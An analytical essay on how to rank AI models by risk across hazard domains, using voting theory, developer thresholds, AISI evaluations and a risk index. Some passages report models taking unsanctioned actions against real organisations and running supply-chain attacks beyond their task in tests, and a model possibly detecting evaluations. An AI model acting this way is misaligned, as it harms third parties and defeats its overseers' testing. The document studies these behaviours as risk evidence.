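Since order is more reliable than distance, we could discard the points and compare each pair of models by which one wins in more domains. In the original example, B beats A in virology and AI research, B beats C in cyber and AI research, and A beats C in cyber and AI research. The overall order is B, A, C, and making the virology test harder wouldn't change it.

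But this rule still gives each domain the same weight. It also ignores how far ahead a model is, so B's eight-point lead over A in AI research counts as much as A's 20-point lead in cyber.

Voting can also fail to produce an order at all. Raise A's virology score from 50 to 75 and C's AI research score from 55 to 62, and the three domains rank the models like this:

| Domain | First | Second | Third |
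| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | A | B | C |
| Virology | C | A | B |
| AI research | B | C | A |

If model A beats model B in two of three domains, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, then whichever model we rank first, another model beats it in a majority of the domains. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

Such cycles also occur with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' results on formal logic questions, counting accuracy, speed and output length as one vote each. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

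Cycles are probably uncommon among hazard domains. Even if three models were ranked at random in each of three domains, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would form a cycle. The rankings also aren't random, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Gordienko and colleagues found that voting gave a consistent order in practically every case when all three votes came from measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases when two of the three came from measures of efficiency. Tests of different hazardous skills are more like measures of accuracy, since models don't score higher on them for being small and fast.

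The original scores for A, B and C can't produce a cycle, because we can line the models up from the hacking specialist through the all-rounder to the virology specialist. In each domain, one model scores highest, and scores fall as we move along the line away from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always combines such rankings into a consistent order if the number of voters is odd.

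When a cycle occurs, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group in which every model beats all models outside the group. This seems better for a risk ranking than forcing the models into an order, since a regulator can watch three models as easily as one.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no other voting rule solves the problem completely. Applied to models and domains, his theorem is about rules that take a ranking from each domain and produce one complete and consistent overall ranking. With at least three models and two domains, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

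1. It works for every possible combination of domain rankings.
2. If every domain ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
3. The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each domain orders X and Y, and not on where other models rank.
4. No single domain always decides the overall order.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce cycles. Rules that count wins always produce an order, but they fail the third condition. Suppose a model earns a point for each model it beats in each domain. In the original example, B gets 4 points, A gets 3 and C gets 2. Then two new models come out that score 80 and 75 in cyber and 40 in the other domains. A now has 9 points and B has 8. B's developer could therefore make B look less risky than A by releasing two such models.

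Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They ranked 15 models on a set of history questions by accuracy, speed and length, and Claude 3 Opus placed ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama-2 to the ranking, Claude 3 Opus fell behind GPT-3.5. Such flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out ranking models by risk. Arrow showed that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but a rule may still work for the combination we have. If the rankings line up as they do for A, B and C, majority voting meets the last three conditions.

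The theorem also applies only to rules that use the order of the models and ignore their scores. A weighted mean of scores can avoid the impossibility, but only if a point in one domain is comparable with a point in another, and we have no common unit of harm for making that comparison.

The fourth condition is less important here than in an election, where voters have a right to have their views counted. A hospital that wants to protect its network can reasonably use the cyber ranking alone.

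### Diversity against stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how unstable rankings are in practice, which Arrow's theorem does not cover. They studied 18 benchmarks that each combine several tasks. Seven average the scores and eleven count wins.

Their measure of diversity runs from 0, when every task ranks the models identically, to 1, when the rankings agree no more than random ones would. To measure instability, they searched for the change that would most disturb the overall ranking even though it should have no effect. In the averaging benchmarks, they simulated replacing some of each task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. In the win-counting benchmarks, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added weaker ones.

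The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the overall ranking was. The correlation between this disagreement, or diversity, and instability was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that count wins, though the comparison included artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which probably raised the first figure. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and at worst 12% of its model pairs changed places. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs changed places.

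These are worst cases. Narrowing the gaps on a task has the same effect as giving the task less weight, so 54% is how much the order could change if someone could reduce a task's weight almost to nothing. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of each task's answers, which is like letting no task lose more than half its weight, 13% of the pairs still changed places. People who agree that cyber and virology are both important could easily disagree about their relative weight by a factor of two.

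A risk ranking that covers hacking, virology and AI research is diverse on purpose. Its publisher could make it more stable by replacing the virology tests with more coding tests, but the ranking would then be less informative about pandemic risk.

### Arguments for one ranking

General capability accounts for so much of the variation in scores that a single number will usually identify the models that could be dangerous in any domain. This is a good reason to ignore models that are far behind. It is a much weaker reason to rank the leaders by that number, because their general scores are so close that they predict the order in any one domain little better than chance. A single number also fails for specialised models, such as one trained only for biology.

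Testing capacity is also limited. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget. An institute that can run only a few such tests has to choose which models to test first, and it can use a general ranking to set the order.

But the riskiest model isn't always the most useful one to test. If everyone already expects a model to come first in cyber, another cyber test may change nothing. Evaluators could learn more from a model that has refused a third of the virology questions and might rank anywhere. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that applies similar reasoning within a single test. It keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are already precise.

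The public also needs a summary, and few ministers or journalists will compare three tables. I expect a single ranking to get more attention than any table of domains, and attention may matter most for a safety warning.

A summary can name the leading model in each domain instead of giving a single ranking. "A leads in hacking and C in virology" is one short sentence, and a minister can use it to decide which experts to call.

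A single ranking can also obscure dangerous capabilities by combining them with many others. Kan and colleagues built their GDPx benchmark to cover the fields where they expect AI to matter most. Its domains include cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement, but also law, finance, quantitative trading and chip design. A model could rank first because of its skill at trading and chip design without being especially dangerous. The benchmark also covers alignment, the work of keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Skill at alignment would raise a model's position in a buyer's ranking but might lower it in a risk ranking.

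### Arguments for several rankings

Someone who wants to misuse AI can pick the best model available for the purpose. What matters for each hazard is then the highest score among the models that person can get, and a model adds to the danger only as far as it raises that maximum. Here is what happens when one of the invented models disappears:

| Model withdrawn | Best cyber score left | Best virology score left | Best AI research score left |
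| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 85 | 68 |
| A | 70 | 85 | 68 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 68 |

Restricting the top model in the averaged ranking would do little to hinder a hacker. Withdrawing B, which has the highest mean, lowers the maximum score in one domain by eight points, compared with 20 points for withdrawing A and 15 for withdrawing C.

This argument assumes that misusers choose the model that is best at their task. Many will use whatever model they already pay for, and some will choose by price. The argument also doesn't apply to harm that a model causes on its own initiative, because nobody chose the model to cause that harm. An AI agent that acts against its instructions can use all its skills, so its abilities in every domain matter.

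Safeguards are another reason for separate rankings, because a developer can guard against one hazard more tightly than another. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cyber and life-science organisations that want to use Claude Mythos 5.2. A model could therefore be the riskiest in cyber and among the safest in biology, even if it were equally skilled in both.

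But safeguards don't always differ much by hazard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rate in November 2026 was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical weapons was 1.4%. The two models' rates for chemical weapons differed much more than Neon's rates for the two hazards, so one ranking of safeguards might work for both chemistry and biology.

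### Harms that need several skills

The rules so far treat each domain as a separate danger, but some harms require several skills at once, so the weakest skill limits the whole project. Suppose a harmful project has three stages, one for each domain, and a model's score in a domain is its chance of completing that stage. A completes the project 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6), B 33% and C 26%. B, the all-rounder, is now the most dangerous model, although it leads in neither cyber nor virology.

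The effect of an improvement also depends on the domain. Ten more points in cyber would raise A's chance from 27% to 30%, while ten more in virology would raise it to 32%. A developer may therefore increase this kind of risk more by improving a model's weakest domain than by extending its best-known strength.

AISI's Zero Energy range shows how much combining skills can matter, even within one domain. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. They also designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the range, despite its high scores on Irregular's short attack tasks. From those scores alone, one would have expected a much smaller gap between it and the Astra models.

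Skills from different domains can also combine. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool gives less protection, and a model's coding rank matters for biological risk.

A model's weakness in one skill limits the project only if the user can't get that skill elsewhere. Someone with access to all three invented models could use A for the cyber stage, C for virology and B for AI research, and would succeed 52% of the time. A human expert could also fill a gap. The danger then depends on all the available models and people, which no ranking of individual models can measure.

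### From capability to risk

The rankings so far compare models by capability. To rank them by risk, we also need to know who can use each model, how well its safeguards hold, and how inclined it is to do harmful things that nobody asked for (its propensity).

In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was probably more capable in cyber than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. On AISI's cyber ranges, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times as often as GPT-5.5. If that ratio held in real attacks and the safeguards were equally good, GPT-5.5 would lead to more successful attacks if more than three times as many attackers could use it. If GPT-5.5's safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers and Mythos Preview had no safeguards, it would take more than 30 times as many. A public release could easily reach more than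 30 times as many attackers as a restricted one.

In the hands of ordinary criminals, then, GPT-5.5 was probably the greater risk. The order could be reversed for a government able to steal a model, or for a dishonest employee at an approved organisation. Mythos Preview may even have reduced the overall risk for a while, because its release was restricted to organisations that were using it to fix their own software.

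Access can change much faster than capability. In November 2026 OpenAI let only vetted security teams use its most capable cyber model. Two weeks later it put models with comparable abilities on sale to the public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. A capability ranking would hardly have changed in those two weeks, but far more people became able to misuse these abilities.

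Even for a model that anyone can use, success in a test doesn't guarantee success in the real world. Mathur reports that, according to AISI's researchers, an attacker would still have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders. The researchers also didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

Propensity is harder to rank than capability because it depends heavily on the situation. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber evaluation 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with cyber safeguards off. It recorded 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. All 19 came from ten runs, so one or two runs with many actions could account for much of the difference between the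 two models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that the public couldn't buy either model in the form AISI tested.

In September AISI compared three OpenAI models in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The first two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those were the counts, two models equally inclined and able to carry out such attacks would differ by that much in less than 1% of comparisons.

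These figures count completed attacks, so they mix propensity with capability. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it rarely tried or that it tried and failed. AISI also warns that the models may have behaved differently if they noticed the environment was simulated.

OpenAI's own tests found the opposite order, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of ordinary use produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. That difference is also too large to be chance, if Sol did the same number of tasks.

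Both results may be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday work but worse in cyber operations. Which model causes more incidents would then depend on what people use them for. At the measured rates, Astra would cause more incidents than Sol if more than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's simulation. The true threshold is probably different, because AISI had switched off safeguards that OpenAI designed to block such attacks, and a completed attack may do far more damage than a typical flagged action.

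## How developers and evaluators report risk by domain

Few organisations try to combine the hazards into one measure of risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide, hazard by hazard, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and AISI publishes its results one domain at a time. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, does give each model a single risk score by averaging its results on six tests.

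### Thresholds at three developers

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and assigns them separately for each hazard. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human involved, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a whole attack on well-protected targets when given only the goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

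In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model would reach the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical. The designation requires OpenAI to use stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026), and warned that the safeguards might block even tasks unrelated to security.

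The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so two evaluators with the same results could disagree about whether a model qualifies.

Anthropic divides the hazards differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the areas it assessed under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against people's intentions. Cyber isn't on the list, and Anthropic reports those results separately.

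Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2.

A model rated "not CB-2" can still be worrying. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 this rating in June, but called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

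The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems more demanding, because a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Mythos 5 came out after the change and might have crossed the threshold as previously worded.

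In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The current version, 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this tier triggers assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but below critical. One of the new levels covers stealth and situational awareness, which concern a model's ability to act without its overseers noticing.

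OpenAI uses "critical" for the upper of its two levels, while Google uses it in the name of every main threshold. A Gemini model that reached a Critical Capability Level in cyber would therefore not necessarily match Astra.

### Why designations don't rank models from different developers

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described the Astra decision as "the first time any model has posed such a risk". OpenAI claimed only that Astra was the first model it had designated at this level. No Claude model could have received the designation earlier, however good it was at hacking, because Anthropic doesn't use OpenAI's scale.

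Astra may well have been the best released model at hacking at the time. The evidence is that it scored well above Mythos 5 when both were given Irregular's test of long operations. OpenAI's label doesn't add to that evidence.

Two invented models show what can go wrong. Suppose that we could measure cyber capability on a common scale and that each developer had set its own threshold:

| Model | Capability | Its developer's threshold | Designation |
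| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 70 | 60 | Dangerous |
| Y | 80 | 90 | Not dangerous |

A less capable model can be above its developer's risk threshold while a more capable model from another developer is below its own, because the two thresholds may differ. We can infer that the model above its threshold is more capable only if that threshold is at least as high as the other model's. Models from the same company usually face the same threshold, so the inference usually works for them. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody knows whose threshold is higher, and Anthropic may not have one for cyber.

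A developer that assigns a risk level as soon as it can't rule it out will label its models earlier than one that waits for proof. If buyers or regulators ranked models by these labels, the careful developer's models would look more dangerous, and developers would have a reason to be less careful.

### What a rank can still do

A threshold determines which safeguards a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the measures that developers attach to their thresholds, which include protecting the model's weights from theft and limiting what users can get from it. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cyber, so OpenAI has to meet the same standard for both, regardless of which is better at hacking.

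Their order matters less for that decision, but it still matters. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so a model just over the threshold and one far beyond it get the same label. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, so a monitoring system fast enough to catch the older model might be too slow for the newer one.

Developers can also use ranks to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research because it did worse on every automated test than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged to be below the threshold. This inference saves work, but it fails if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5 or if the tests miss something that Sonnet 5 does better. It also wouldn't have worked if Mythos 5 had been above the threshold, because Sonnet 5 could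 then have been on either side.

Opus 5 was harder to place this way because its research ability was comparable to Mythos 5's, so Anthropic also judged it directly. It found that Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's own researchers and engineers.

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to decide which models to test first. Suppose they have a reliable ranking of seven models in biology, from most to least capable, and a full assessment of each takes months. They can start with the fourth. If it crosses the threshold, so do the three above it, and they test the sixth next. If it doesn't, neither do the three below it, and they test the second next. Three assessments are enough to determine which of the seven cross the threshold. The ranking has to come from biology tests, though, and it has to be right near the threshold, where two close models are most likely to be in the wrong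 order.

Anthropic's framework now gives comparisons between models a larger role. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview evaluations, describes a February 2026 change that put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous Risk Report, which covers all the company's models. The change is a sensible response to saturated tests, but outsiders will find it harder to check a judgement about overall risk than a claim that a model failed a particular test.

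### AISI's trends by domain

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. For each domain, it charts the best score any model had reached by each date. It doesn't name the models, because AISI wants to show the direction of progress rather than compare developers.

This works well for showing how quickly models are improving. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling at least every eight months. Someone worried about misuse may also care more about the best result in each domain than about which model achieved it, although AISI sometimes tests models before release or with different safeguards from the public version.

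The charts don't show which hazard is closest to causing harm, because AISI measures biology and cyber on very different scales. Biology looks further advanced because the best models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts, while in cyber they had only begun to complete expert-level tasks. But the 60% figure depends on the experts' average, which was 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. If the experts had averaged 80%, no model could have beaten them by more than 25%. In cyber, AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need.

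AISI compared models on how well their safeguards resist attack. Scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.31). Even if the correlation is positive, the more capable of two models would be the better protected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming scores are roughly normally distributed.

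The developer's effort seems to matter more. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but over seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. They often found a model's safeguards much easier to get past on subjects other than biological misuse. Gray Swan's similar rates for chemical and biological weapons, given earlier, are consistent with this because both concern weapons of mass destruction. A ranking of safeguards would still need separate columns for biology and cyber.

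### How far behind the open models are

AISI does name models when the question requires it. In July 2026 it estimated how far the best open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber. For each open-weight model, it looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

| Open model | Short cyber tasks | The Last Ones (simulated network) |
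| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best cyber models even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leaders on the simulated network.

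The lag had been six to ten months in 2025, so open models were catching up, although a lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. In April 2026, after Opus 4.6 and before GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 could therefore match Opus 4.6, a February model, and still be far behind the best model of June. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

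The match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is also less certain at expert level, because only eight of AISI's 70 short tasks were that hard. A model that solves half of eight tasks has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the two models could differ quite a lot on expert tasks without AISI detecting it.

Price could change the ranking for some attackers. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but the extra attempts won't help if the model lacks a skill that one of the steps requires.

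Even with these limits, the lag suggests how long defenders have before a dangerous ability is available without safeguards, which a threshold alone does not. If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Astra's level, an open model would reach it between January and April 2027, though that is a rough guide at best. In July, three months after the April jumps, Kimi K3 still couldn't complete a single browser exploit on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did nothing to block such work.

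AISI states that its result can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) leaves this limit out of its headline but includes it in its first sentence. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that open models were also four to seven months behind in virology, which AISI did not test for this comparison.

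The lag depends on the test, even for general capability. For 2025, AISI estimated it at four months on Artificial Analysis's index and up to eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that developers may tune open models for the popular benchmarks, or that open models struggle more with long tasks. The 2026 cyber results fit the second explanation, because both open models did relatively worse on the 32-step network than on the short tasks.

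### One index for risk

The Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard has separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced it in late 2025. The Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, lower is safer, and the score is an average of six tests:

| Test | What raises a model's risk score |
| --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Giving useful answers to biology questions with possible harmful uses |
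| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attempts to get round its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Being more confident than its accuracy justifies |
| MASK | Giving deliberately false answers under pressure |
| Machiavelli | Deceiving and exploiting others in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Taking harmful actions in text adventure games |

At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model, with a score of 33.6, and ranked second on average for capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both capability leaderboards but came ninth on risk. For these two models, the capability ranking would have been a poor guide to the risk ranking. These rankings are a year old, and none of the models that lead in late 2026 existed then.

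The two rankings differ partly because the Risk Index mostly measures how a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold. None of its six tests measures skill at breaking into networks or doing AI research. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without its Risk Index changing, and a weak model that did whatever anyone asked could look more dangerous on the index than a strong one that usually refused. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI and SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index instead each measure ability in a single hazardous domain.

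A simple average weights the six tests equally, so 30 extra points on virology raise it as much as 30 extra points on overconfidence. A biosecurity official, however, would worry much more about the virology score.

Overconfidence is also an odd component of the Risk Index because scoring it could reward capability. Suppose a model claims to be 90% sure of its answers and gets 20% of them right, a gap of 70 points. A more knowledgeable model that is just as sure but gets 50% right has a gap of 40. If the test scored that gap directly, the second model's Risk Index would be five points lower simply because it knew more.

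The newsletter also mentions that Anthropic's audit found signs that Opus 4.5 could detect when it was being evaluated. If it detected that the scenarios in Machiavelli or MASK were artificial and behaved better in them, its score would understate the risk in ordinary use.

The index is good evidence that Opus 4.5 behaved better on average than Gemini 3 Pro on these six tests in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety ran all the models itself on the same tests, so a difference between two models is unlikely to come from one developer's choice of settings. This result does not show whether Opus 4.5 was less likely to contribute to a disaster, because that depends on abilities the index leaves out.

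### Reading the formats together

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models. A company with good safety practices may still make the model that is most dangerous if stolen, so a good grade can't replace the other reporting formats.

| Format | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's threshold | Which safeguards the developer thinks the model needs for that hazard | Whether a rival's model is more capable |
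| Unnamed trend by domain | How fast the best models are improving at a type of task | Which model to restrict, or which hazard is closest to causing harm |
| Lag in one domain | Roughly how old an ability is when open models match it | The lag in other domains, or after the next jump |
| Single risk index | Which model did better on average on the chosen tests | Which hazard drives the score, or what the model could do in skills not tested |
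| Company grade | How reviewers judge the company's practices | How dangerous any one of its models is |

Rankings also go out of date faster than threshold classifications. A claim that a model is "the safest frontier model" may be wrong as soon as the next model comes out. GPT-6 Astra will still meet OpenAI's Critical threshold after better models appear, unless OpenAI changes the definition.
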